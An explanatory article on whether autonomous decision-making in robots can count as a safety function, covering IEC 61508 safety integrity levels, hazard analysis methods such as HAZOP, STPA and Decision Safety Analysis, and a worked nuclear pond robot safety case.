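# Autonomous decision-making as part of a safety function

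## What a safety function is and why autonomy is usually kept out of it

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, to prevent a particular harmful event. Examples include a switch that cuts power to a factory press when someone opens its gate and a valve that vents a boiler before the pressure can burst it. To put a dangerous machine into service, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a specified use and place. In it, they credit each safety function with the share of the risk it removes.

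Some robots and vehicles are now autonomous, meaning that they select their own actions from what they sense, without a person approving each one. The navigation software of a wheeled robot inspecting a plant room, for example, can misjudge a gap and steer the robot into a pipe, but it can also detect the pipe in time and steer the robot away. Safety cases usually count the steering error as a hazard but give no credit for the avoidance. They credit a simpler device instead, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motors.

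How much credit, if any, can the steering-away also earn? *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) works through an example safety case for a hypothetical robot in a nuclear storage pond. It concludes that existing ways of analysing hazards still apply to autonomous machines, but a gap remains wherever the autonomy itself is meant to form part of the safety function.

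### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, reprints the main definitions.

The equipment under control is the machine that could do the harm. For the inspection robot, this is the chassis, wheels and motors. The control system, which counts as separate, is the cameras, computer and navigation software. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", such as an eighty-kilogram robot moving at walking pace. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the robot striking the pipe. A safe state is a condition of the machine that prevents that harm, such as standing still with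 the motors unpowered. A safety function is a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment under control "in respect of a specific hazardous event".

The last phrase ties the function to a single event, so a bumper switch may protect the pipe but do nothing for a technician whose fingers are in the robot's arm. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, so it allows a function that chooses between braking and swerving. HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain) already counts a human decision-maker as part of the safety-related system when an operator has to respond to an alarm. It assumes that the operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten, or one time in a hundred where the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. The difficulties for autonomy arise when someone has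 to state how often the function fails and give evidence for that figure.

A safety case that claims credit for a safety function must account for everything the function needs to work, including power supplies. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones, which need continued effort and so depend heavily on those supplies. Cutting power to the robot's motors is passive, and a flat battery would also stop them. Steering round the pipe is active, and it depends on a charged battery, working motors, a sensor that detects the pipe and a clear space to steer into.

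### Random and systematic failure

A relay contact can weld shut after fifty thousand operations, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail this way, but a manufacturer who tests enough relays can work out how often it happens, and a second relay in series makes it much less likely that the power stays on.

The IEC defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors. For example, if a robot's navigation software discards anything thinner than two centimetres as noise, the robot will drive into every pipe thinner than that in its path. Repair would not help, because nothing has broken, and neither would a second computer running the same program, because it would discard the same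 pipes.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two systems from one cause. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, describes two ways to make it less likely: diversity, which means doing the same job with systems that have different attributes, and segregation, which means putting distance or a barrier between the systems. Segregation works well against fire but does not help with the thin pipes.

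Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. When safety functions were all hardware, engineers concentrated on random failure, but as software took over those functions, they turned to errors in specification and design. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of IEC 61508 that holds the definitions, states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a developer to claim the target figure if the developer has met all the requirements of the standard. A failure probability claimed for a piece of software is therefore based more on how people built it than on measurements of how often it fails.

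### Safety integrity levels

IEC sorts safety functions by reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). To measure that reliability, HSE uses the probability of failure on demand for functions called on at most once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those called on more often. A reference poster from PR electronics, an instrument manufacturer, lists the SIL bands for both measures.

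| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ (one in a million to one in 100,000) |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one above it in the table. The two columns match because a year is roughly 10,000 hours, so a function with about one demand a year falls in the same band in either unit. For a single system, IEC accepts no claim of failure figures lower than those in the bottom row, because it considers these about the best that relatively complex systems can achieve.

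An engineer finds the level that a low-demand function needs by dividing the hazard rate that the site can tolerate, *h*, by the demand rate, *d*, as in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*. Say the navigation software heads for a pipe once a year, and the site can tolerate one collision in 200 years. The stopping function may then fail on at most *h*/*d* = 0.005 of demands, which is SIL 2. If the navigation is so poor that it heads for a pipe every hour, this division no longer applies, because a demand will follow any dangerous failure of the stopping function almost at once. The function must then fail less than once in 200 years, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is also SIL 2 in the high-demand column.

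Better navigation means fewer demands, and so a lower *d*, but HSE limits the credit autonomy can be given for this. The failure rate claimed for a control system that is not safety-related can be no better than 10⁻⁵ per hour, about one failure in eleven years. Navigation that needs to fail less often than that is a safety-related system and has to be developed as one.

Meeting a SIL takes a lot of work because it sets development requirements as well as a failure target. According to HSE, these requirements cover the system's configuration, its fault tolerance, the share of faults it detects by itself, and the methods used to write its software. They apply throughout the system's life, from hazard evaluation and specification to maintenance and modification. Successful trials alone therefore don't show that a robot has reached SIL 2, even if it stops short of the pipe in all 1,000.

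These rules come from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010. The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, whose members help revise the standard.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A SIL covers one function, but whether the robot may run at all depends on the whole safety case. In British nuclear practice, the safety case sets out a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, as in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026, draft for consultation). For the bumper switch, the trail is short. The claim is that the robot will not strike a pipe hard enough to break it. The argument is that the bumper reaches ten centimetres ahead of the chassis and the robot stops within six centimetres once the switch cuts the power. The evidence is a set of stopping distances on wet and dry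 floors, failure data for the switch and a record of monthly tests. If the navigation software replaces the switch, the claim can stay the same, but the argument has to cover every arrangement of pipes, lighting and clutter in which the robot might have to detect an obstacle and choose a way round it.

Developers must do more than reach the target figure. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges British employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Anderson and Dennis explain that developers show this first by following established good practice, and turn to a cost-benefit analysis only where good practice does not fit. Developers should also compare the options and prefer the simplest effective one. This favours the bumper, because whoever proposes steering has to explain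 why a switch would not do. ALARP can occasionally favour steering, for example if the bumper tends to strand the robot where a person must go in and fetch it, and steering would avoid that at modest cost. The developer then has to justify leaving the steering out.

### Why engineers separate protection from control

In ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's own inspectors, a safety system is one that acts in response to a fault. For doubtful cases, the guide suggests imagining the system removed and asking whether normal operation would continue. It illustrates this with a drawing of a tightrope walker above a net, where the walk does not depend on the net. Most obstacle avoidance fails this test, because a robot that steers round pipes all day could not do its ordinary work without the steering. Avoidance that acts only after something has gone wrong, when the robot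 is already on a course it should never have taken, has a better claim to be a safety system. ONR treats alarms in the same way. An alarm within the plant's expected range belongs to control, while an alarm beyond that range, to which an operator responds with a safety action, is a safety system.

The main reason for the separation is independence. Suppose again that the navigation system steers the robot toward a pipe once a year, and that the stopping function fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the robot hits a pipe about once a century. Now suppose the stopping function uses the navigation camera, and a dirty lens causes half of the bad courses. In those cases both systems miss the pipe, so the robot hits one about every two years. Making the stopping function otherwise a hundred times more reliable changes almost nothing. This is why ONR tells inspectors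 to give no credit for a safety system that is part of the control system whose failure starts the fault, unless the site operator can show that the shared parts cannot stop the protection from working.

Simplicity matters because people can analyse simple things. For safety systems that incorporate complex technology, ONR's usual limit is a failure probability on the order of 0.1 per demand, interpreted in the guide as 0.3. A function that fails three times in ten does not reach even SIL 1. The 0.1 limit also applies to a safety system that shares components with another system, partly because a later change to the other system may damage the protection without anyone noticing. A sufficiently strong justification can override these defaults. Having a single purpose is likewise a "very strong preference" rather than an absolute requirement. An autonomous function is therefore possible in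 principle, but its developer starts from a low default reliability and has to justify any claim to a better one.

ONR also expects periodic tests to be fully effective for every part that delivers the safety function, and it wants sensors to measure the dangerous quantity as directly as possible. Pressure drop across a plate is an acceptable way to detect flow in a pipe, but pump speed needs a specific justification because a pump can turn while nothing flows. A technician can test the robot's whole bumper function by pressing the bumper and watching the wheels stop, but no equivalent test exists for the judgement that a grey shape ahead is a pipe and that the gap to its left is wide enough.

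Keeping autonomy out of the safety function has drawbacks. A bumper can only stop the robot, and ONR warns that protection acting at the wrong moment can itself create hazards.

### Automatic, autonomous and learned

Arguments about AI in safety functions often confuse being automatic, being autonomous and being learned. An emergency stop that trips when the bumper switch closes is automatic because it has one condition and one response, with nothing to choose. A rule-based agent repeatedly senses, selects an action by explicit rules and acts. For example, it might turn left if an obstacle is ahead and the left side is clear, and stop if neither side is clear. It is autonomous, though it has learned nothing. An image classifier that has learned from labelled pictures to tell pipes from shadows is not autonomous, because another part of the robot has to act on the label. A driving policy trained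 by trial and error is both autonomous and learned.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They note that developers can use conventional software, machine learning or both for understanding and deciding. They regard decision-making by a machine that lacks a person's grasp of context as the most fundamental safety problem, and machine learning as an important second. Their example of long-standing autonomy is London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record but little to decide, because barriers keep people off the track and signals control the traffic.

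Definitions of "autonomous" vary. McDermid and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can operate independently of human control. In the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the word applies only to systems that can change their own operating domain or goals without outside intervention. Under that definition, a robot that completes its entire mission alone is fully automated but not autonomous.

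The objections to autonomy in a safety function concern different properties of the system. A dirty lens on a shared camera defeats both a rule-based agent and a trained network. Letting an agent choose among actions multiplies the situations a tester must cover, whether or not the agent uses learning. If it does, its behaviour comes from data, and there may be no complete specification to check it against. Some functional safety standards forbid AI technology outright. An agent with a few dozen readable rules, its own sensor and one narrow job avoids many of these problems, even though people may call it AI.

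## What hazard analysis covers and misses when a robot decides for itself

An engineer who wants to count a robot's steering as a safety function has to know what harm the steering could cause as well as what harm it prevents. Engineers look for possible harm through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can be dangerous and the measures needed against each. For machinery, they usually follow the general standard ISO 12100, but *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes the standard's procedures as too generic for the problems robots pose. Researchers have therefore adapted more specific methods, most of which were developed when a person made the difficult decisions.

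### Three methods and one decision

Suppose the plant-room inspection robot is driving along a corridor and detects a crate ahead. The gap on the left is wider, so the navigation software decides to pass the crate on that side.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a design, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. For example, if a robot's left motor loses power during a turn, the robot swings too far left and hits the wall. If the laser scanner freezes, the software steers using an outdated scan of the corridor. FMEA handles broken parts well, but it misses accidents in which every part works as designed, as can happen when a technician steps out of a doorway on the left and the robot hits her.

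Engineers can extend FMEA to cover tasks as well as parts. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes an FMEA of a search-and-rescue robot in which one failure occurs when the operator sends the robot somewhere and its obstacle avoidance stops it from going there. The paper then uses fault trees, which diagram how basic events combine to cause a failure and can be used to calculate its probability. The probabilities were difficult to estimate because failure rates for software and human operators are hard to find. For a fully autonomous robot, even predicting all the basic events is difficult.

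A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. A team takes each thing that crosses the system's boundary, such as a fluid, a force or a signal, and combines it with a fixed list of guidewords. For the robot's steering command, some of the results might be:

| Guideword | What the robot does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Drives straight on | Hits the crate |
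| More | Swings out too far | Hits the left wall |
| Less | Turns too little | Clips the corner of the crate |
| Reverse | Passes on the right | Jams in the narrower gap |
| As well as | Turns left and also raises its arm | Pulls down a cable |
| Late | Turns when it is already at the crate | Hits the crate |

The team can fill in this table without finding a broken part, so HAZOP can catch bad steering from any cause. But each row describes a departure from passing on the left, and no guideword prompts the team to ask whether the robot should have passed on the left.

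System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, does prompt that question. Its premise is that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains in analysing a robot for breast X-ray imaging. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four questions they ask about each command: could it lead to a hazard if the controller gives it, if the controller does not give it, if it comes too early, too late or out of sequence, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

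Going left is hazardous if someone is coming out of the doorway. Failing to go left, or turning too late, is hazardous if the robot then drives into the crate. If the robot straightens up too soon, its rear corner catches the crate. The analysts then look for causes. The software might send the robot left because the crate hides the doorway from the scanner, or because the map marks the door as locked. The analysts derive constraints from these causes, such as a rule that the robot may not pass on a side where it cannot see every doorway within two metres.

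A team using STPA will therefore identify the scenario with the technician, provided that someone thinks of doorways. STPA doesn't estimate how often she will be in a doorway or how often the robot will fail to detect her. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) proposes using STPA for fully automated vehicles to extend the car industry's existing process, in which engineers mostly rely on FMEA and fault trees.

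### Harm when nothing has failed

*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of an office robot that may drive into a glass door because its sensors cannot detect transparent material. This can happen even if the sensors meet their specification and the software runs as its programmers intended.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. A separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from performance limits, such as the robot's inability to see glass, and from foreseeable misuse, such as a technician stacking toolboxes on the robot until it tips over. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* that engineers who look only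 for malfunctions will miss the hazards ISO 21448 covers.

Looking for malfunctions can also produce far too many results. Under ISO 26262, engineers combine a system's malfunctions with the situations it operates in. Graubohm and colleagues cite a project that did this for a driverless vehicle protecting roadworks on a hard shoulder and found more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Many of these led to the same hazards, because different malfunctions can make a vehicle move in the same way. For example, at least nine kinds of fault, from inaccurate lane detection to a defective wheel, can make a car drift into oncoming traffic.

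Their remedy is to start from the vehicle's movement instead of the fault. For each scene, they examine every way the vehicle can depart from the desired behaviour, whereas the usual procedure examines every malfunction. If nine faults all cause the same drift, then 100 scenes give 900 scenarios under the usual procedure and 100 under theirs. A car can depart from the desired behaviour in six main ways: speeding up, slowing down or changing course when it shouldn't, and failing to do each of these when it should. Because engineers don't need a fault to start from, they also catch a swerve that no malfunction explains, such as one that a shadow sets off.

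The difficulty is that someone has to state the desired behaviour for every scene. This is easy for a car following an empty lane. For the robot in the corridor, someone has to decide in advance whether it should go left when the door is open, and whether it should when the door is closed.

### Encounters outside the robot's task

In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed the design of a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch a drink and deliver it. Over six sessions, they applied guidewords that the University of York had derived from software failures: omission, commission, early, late, coarse error and subtle error. They found many internal failures, such as a weak grip that lets a cup slide out. But the discussion kept returning to the café. A robot that crosses the room too fast might knock over a chair or a child, and the team could not judge the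 severity without knowing which. The guidewords did not help the team list what the robot might meet, and the only outside objects that came up were part of its task.

The team concluded that guidewords that seem complete could make a manufacturer think its hazard analysis was complete too. Published analyses of a walking-aid robot and of a therapy robot for disabled children had the same gap. The team used the term "mission interactions" for encounters that a robot's task requires and "non-mission interactions" for all others. A driverless railway has few non-mission interactions because its builders fence off the track, whereas a robot waiter may need most of its abilities just to cope with them.

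Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, the method that came out of this work, puts a survey of the surroundings before the usual analysis. The analysts go through three groups of things:

- features of the place, such as floors, steps and lighting
- objects without purposes of their own, which they sort by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, with the volumes split into fixed, movable and moving
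- agents, meaning automatic machines, other robots, animals and people

For each item, analysts record how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what would follow, and which safety measures would help. In the plant room, a hanging cable is classed as a line, the crate as a movable volume, and the technician as an agent.

The first trial with outsiders involved four people and lasted less than two hours. The participants noted that the robot waiter could slip on spilled liquid or broken glass and lose track of its position as a result, and that it could trip on a doorstep and fall on someone. Their measures included slower travel, a sensor for irregularities in the floor, and choosing a site without small steps. The trial shows that newcomers can use the method, but nobody measured how many hazards they missed. The categories cover everything only at an abstract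 level, and the inventors admit that the choice of categories is arbitrary. A team still has to think of specific hazards such as glass doors, though the heading "surface obstacles" may remind it to look for them.

### Decisions whose safety depends on context

Passing the crate on the left is safe when the door is closed but dangerous when someone is walking through it. Context also affects how severe the harm is. A robot that would bruise an adult could break a small child's bones, and on a wet floor its wheels may slip under braking, making it hit harder than expected. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) gives both examples.

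Osborne and colleagues therefore describe a hazardous scenario by combining what the robot is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, a shuttle approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is coming from the right, and the shuttle enters. The method that they build on this, Decision Safety Analysis, has five steps:

1. Identify the features of the operating domain that matter to the task.
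2. Find the points where the robot has to decide, and list its options. These can involve only what the robot controls, which for a vehicle is speed and direction.
3. Combine each option with the real state of the world and with what the robot believes about it.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination.
5. Find measures against the hazardous outcomes, using a HAZOP restricted to the parts of the process that could lead to them.

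They tried it on small robots that deliver packages inside a university building. One analysis concerned a blind corner with an object in the robot's path. With four options, a corner that is either there or not, and a robot that either believes in it or doesn't, there are 16 combinations. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Is there a blind corner? | Does the robot believe there is? | Decision | Outcome |
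|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Take another route | Correct |
| Yes | No | Take another route | Safe, but the robot has misunderstood its surroundings |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Possibly unsafe, because the stop is sudden |

In the third row, the robot has a mistaken belief but does the right thing by luck. If a trial counted only collisions, this run would be a success, although the same belief could cause a crash on the next run. Anyone who wants credit for the decision therefore needs to record the robot's belief as well as its action.

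The whole study produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building's management system and the rest for the robots. One requires a robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches a blind corner. For comparison, the team also ran a full HAZOP-UML analysis, which applies guidewords to software design diagrams. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) had tested the method on three robot projects, including a walking aid and a factory robot that shares its space with workers. At York, HAZOP-UML generated 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots.

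The comparison is good evidence that Decision Safety Analysis saves effort, but much weaker evidence that it finds everything, since the same group ran both analyses from the same description of the building. If that description leaves out a glass door, both analyses can miss it. Osborne and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise beyond one robot system in one controllable building.

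### No driver to take over and no single safe state

ISO 26262 allows for the possibility that a person may be able to prevent harm. Engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen, and controllability, the chance that the driver or someone else nearby can avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D. For example, a steering fault that could kill someone in everyday traffic is level B if nearly every driver could correct it, and level D if many drivers could not. A car without a driver has nobody to correct the fault, so the same fault may need level D unless people nearby, such as pedestrians, can be expected to avoid the harm.

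Keeping a person involved doesn't fully restore the assumption. McDermid and colleagues think shared control may carry more risk than full autonomy, because people find it hard to supervise an automated system and take over from it.

Stopping can be dangerous, though hazard analysis for machinery often assumes it is safe. A car that brakes at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit by the car behind. A delivery robot that stops in a corridor may block someone's way out. Hawkins and colleagues consider an automatic insulin pump that can increase, decrease or maintain the dose, or stop. Each of these options could harm the patient at some blood sugar level.

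The SACE process, which includes Decision Safety Analysis, is used to build a whole safety case for autonomous systems. Its eight stages begin with defining the operating domain and finding hazardous scenarios, then cover requirements, design, failures, operation outside the domain, and verification. The third stage replaces the single safe state with a safe operating concept, which specifies the observable behaviour the system needs to deal with each hazardous scenario. For instance, a car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to have time to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly.

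The concept can also include a reduced operating domain for use after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed until it reaches a safe place to let people off. Developers can instead keep the domain and reduce what the system does for itself. A car might still keep its lane, for example, but hand everything else to the driver. Both responses are active in HSE's sense, because the vehicle has to keep sensing and steering to carry them out. If several responses are available, the machine also has to choose among them while running, so the choice of fallback is another decision to verify.

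### Case studies of STPA and the views of regulators

In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023), Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues applied STPA to a robot that works alongside people and to an autonomous mobile robot. They produced a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems and a more systematic way to structure some of the steps. They also found differences between analysing a new system and an existing one, and they stress the importance of using the right vocabulary. For example, "the robot avoids the crate" could mean that the robot detects the crate, chooses a side or turns its wheels.

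Some systems change their own behaviour while running, so a command that was safe when analysts examined it may later become unsafe. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to cover such changes at the design stage. They tested the extension on three systems from the research literature and concluded that the method is applicable. Measuring how many hazards it misses would require comparing its results with an independent analysis or accident records.

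In September 2024, HSE, ONR and four other British bodies, covering rail, shipping, aviation and the environment, discussed autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted systematic hazard analysis from the early stages of design. They also wanted developers to state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. The group that considered a nuclear robot recommended limiting safety claims to the parts that are autonomous and using hardware to compensate for software errors. Participants listed evaluating the safety of the robot's decisions as a challenge, but left the choice of method open.

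### Whether the definitions need to change

McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems. Engineers should still look for single points of failure, for example, but they need extra methods for decisions and for machine learning. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen went further in 2024, arguing that the usual definitions of safety, which centre on reducing the risk from identified hazards, carry over assumptions from vehicles with human drivers. A human driver also obeys the law and notices when conditions have become too bad to continue, and a driverless vehicle must do both itself.

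The existing definitions work well for the plant-room robot. IEC's definition of a hazard does not mention failure, so it always covered the glass door, the wet floor and the technician in the doorway. Engineers missed these hazards because their methods started from parts and tasks. "Safe state" is harder to apply. Standing still prevents a collision with the crate but may block an exit, and the definition of a safety function concerns one hazardous event at a time, so it doesn't determine which event should take priority. An engineer can analyse the blocked exit as a second hazardous event and then rank the two.

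Koopman and Widen have a stronger case on public roads. Most people would say that a driverless car that holds up a fire engine has behaved unsafely, even though it has hit nobody and may have no fault. McDermid and colleagues cover this case by including a duty to give way to emergency services in the safe operating concept. They also accept that the established account of how faults lead to errors and then to failures needs reconsidering for autonomy and machine learning. The remaining disagreement matters less for a single protective function in a closed building than for a car in traffic.

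### Specifying a decision as a protective measure

Changing the definitions would not be enough to give the steering credit for preventing harm. These methods all list ways a decision can cause harm, but they seldom specify how well a decision must perform when it is meant to prevent harm. For example, one of the York requirements is that the robot "shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners". No sensor achieves this every time, and the requirement sets no acceptable rate of false detections. The sentence templates in SACE include a trigger and a response but no deadline or failure rate. ISO 26262 comes closer because it attaches an integrity level to each safety goal, but engineers derive those goals from malfunctions.

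To claim credit for passing the crate on the left, a developer would need to specify at least six things. With made-up figures, they might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the inspection robot |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The robot strikes a person or an object in the corridor |
| Trigger | Something at least 10 cm wide is in the robot's path, 2 m ahead |
| Required action | Pass on a side with at least 80 cm of clear floor and no hidden doorway, or stop if neither side qualifies |
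| Deadline | Begin the turn within 0.8 seconds of the trigger |
| Operating domain | Dry, level, lit corridors at least 2 m wide, with no glass doors, at speeds up to 1 m per second |
| Integrity | At most 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 1 |

If the robot needs 1.2 metres to steer clear, it has 0.8 metres left in which to detect the crate, choose a side and begin to turn. At 1 metre per second, its deadline for turning is therefore 0.8 seconds after the trigger. If it can stop within half a metre, it can still avoid hitting the crate by braking up to 1.5 seconds after the trigger. The developer could therefore require it to brake whenever it misses the deadline for turning.

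The operating domain limits what the developer has to prove. If it excludes glass doors, a known weakness of the sensors, the developer doesn't have to show that the robot can handle them, but someone has to make sure that nobody installs one. Hazard analysts also use the operating domain to decide which surroundings to survey.

The integrity figure corresponds to one collision in 50 years of continuous running. That is a lower failure rate than HSE lets anyone claim for an ordinary control system, so the developer would have to build the steering as a safety-related system. The developer can estimate part of the figure from test data on motors and scanners. But a turn toward the technician also counts as a dangerous failure, even if every part is working, and component failure data can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

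## A nuclear pond robot with two ways to prevent a collision

Anderson and Dennis examined the choice between a stop switch and a steering decision for a floating robot. Their hypothetical robot, loosely based on a surface vessel called Lilypad, surveys a storage pond at a nuclear site to help with the clean-up. Such ponds hold spent reactor fuel in water more than ten metres deep. The robot's software combines explicit rules with learned components. The Robotics and AI for Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, a British research programme, supported the work, which builds on a 2021 white paper by Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues on principles for developing and assuring autonomous systems in hazardous environments. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which operates the Sellafield nuclear site, commented on the safety case.

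### The hazard and the claim

The robot could cause harm in several ways. Its propellers could splash contaminated water, it could break down where nobody can retrieve it, or hydrogen at the pond's surface could explode. The safety case concentrates on a collision with the pond's structure or contents. Anderson and Dennis assume that a hazard analysis has shown that collisions need a safety function, and that a comparison of options has shown that the job needs an autonomous robot.

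They put the radiation dose from a collision at under 2 millisieverts, roughly what an average person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year. They base the figure on experience of this kind of environment, and a real site operator would substitute its own. The same measures would suit a dose of up to 20 millisieverts. The dose depends on what is in the pond, so the robot's designers can do little about it and try to make collisions rarer instead. Anderson and Dennis call a measure of this kind an occurrence barrier. Barriers that limit the harm after a collision are usually outside the robot.

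The claim at the top of the safety case is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. Six branches support it:

- a study of the options, with reasons for the choice
- the identification and analysis of hazards
- the safety requirements that follow from the hazards
- a design that meets those requirements
- operation within the site's safety management system
- compliance with standards and established good practice

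Several of the boxes are placeholders because the robot is hypothetical and has no test records. The design branch leads to a claim that the collision risk is under control, where the argument splits into two methods. Method 1 is a guard that stops the robot, and Method 2 is a control system that steers it away. A developer would normally keep one method and delete the other, but a developer who needed both would have to combine them into a single argument.

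On a British nuclear site, the argument for a computer-based safety function has two "legs", production excellence and independent confidence building. Production excellence is evidence that the developers controlled the work well from specification to verification. In independent confidence building, other people check the finished software on the hardware that will run it, and they also check the test programme. They may use statistical testing, or static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

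### Method 1: whiskers that cut the power

Flexible whiskers surround the robot. When one touches a wall, it presses a microswitch, which opens the contacts of a safety relay and cuts power to the propellers. The water then slows the robot down.

Like the bumper switch on the inspection robot, this guard can support a strong claim because it is simple, easy to test and separate from the navigation.

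But the whiskers act only on contact, so they have to reach further than the robot coasts. If it drifts for another 15 centimetres after losing power, a 10-centimetre whisker will not prevent it from hitting the wall. The robot also ends up unpowered beside the obstacle, where any water current can move it and somebody may have to free it. A robot that could steer or reverse would avoid both problems. Anderson and Dennis call the guard "relatively crude" for this reason.

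The guard also depends partly on the navigation. If the robot keeps running into things, the switches wear out, and operators may start to ignore or disable the guard. Anderson and Dennis therefore want a minimal claim that demands on the guard will be rare, which in practice means a claim about how well the robot normally steers. They are reasonably certain that a site could use Method 1 today.

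### Method 2: rules that steer away

The steering method takes more steps:

1. An image classifier, which is a learned component, detects obstacles in the camera pictures.
2. A separate collision sensor, using ultrasound or lidar (laser ranging), also detects obstacles.
3. A one-out-of-two vote passes on an alarm if either of them reports an obstacle.
4. A rule-based agent receives the alarm and selects an evasive action, such as steering away or reversing.
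5. Conventional control software turns that action into propeller commands.
6. A watchdog timer checks that the evasion happens in time. If it does not, the watchdog triggers a default action, such as the complete stop of Method 1.

Only some of these parts are credited. Anderson and Dennis do not discuss credit for the vote or the watchdog separately, but the argument depends on both.

| Part | How developers build it | Credit |
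|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Training on data | None |
| Any learned parts of the navigation planner | Training on data | None |
| Ultrasonic or lidar sensor | Conventional methods, to a standard such as IEC 61508 | Yes, for detecting the obstacle |
| One-out-of-two vote | Simple logic | Needed, because every alarm passes through it |
| Rule-based agent | Explicit rules, with a formal proof | Yes, for choosing the evasive action |
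| Motion control | Conventional methods, to the same kind of standard | Yes, for carrying out the action |
| Watchdog and default stop | A timer and a power cut | Needed, for meeting the deadline |

The safety case therefore relies on very little of what most people would call AI. The only credited decision-making component is a set of written rules. Every component trained on data could fail without affecting the safety claim, provided that it fails by missing obstacles.

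Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible at present to place a claim on the learned parts. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains the difficulty for each leg. Production excellence normally means following good practice, which for machine learning is hard to identify and soon out of date. Following it would also achieve less than it does for ordinary software, because developers can seldom trace a wrong answer to a design choice and correct it without disturbing other answers. Independent checkers have to treat the trained model largely as a black box. Its output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct answers for two pictures don't guarantee a correct answer for a picture halfway between them.

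A reviewer can read the rules, and software called a model checker can explore every state they allow. The control system would still need a failure probability. Anderson and Dennis suggest deriving it from a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, a form of FMEA that also ranks the failures. That analysis covers broken parts but not situations that the rules handle badly, so the argument has to rely on the proof for those.

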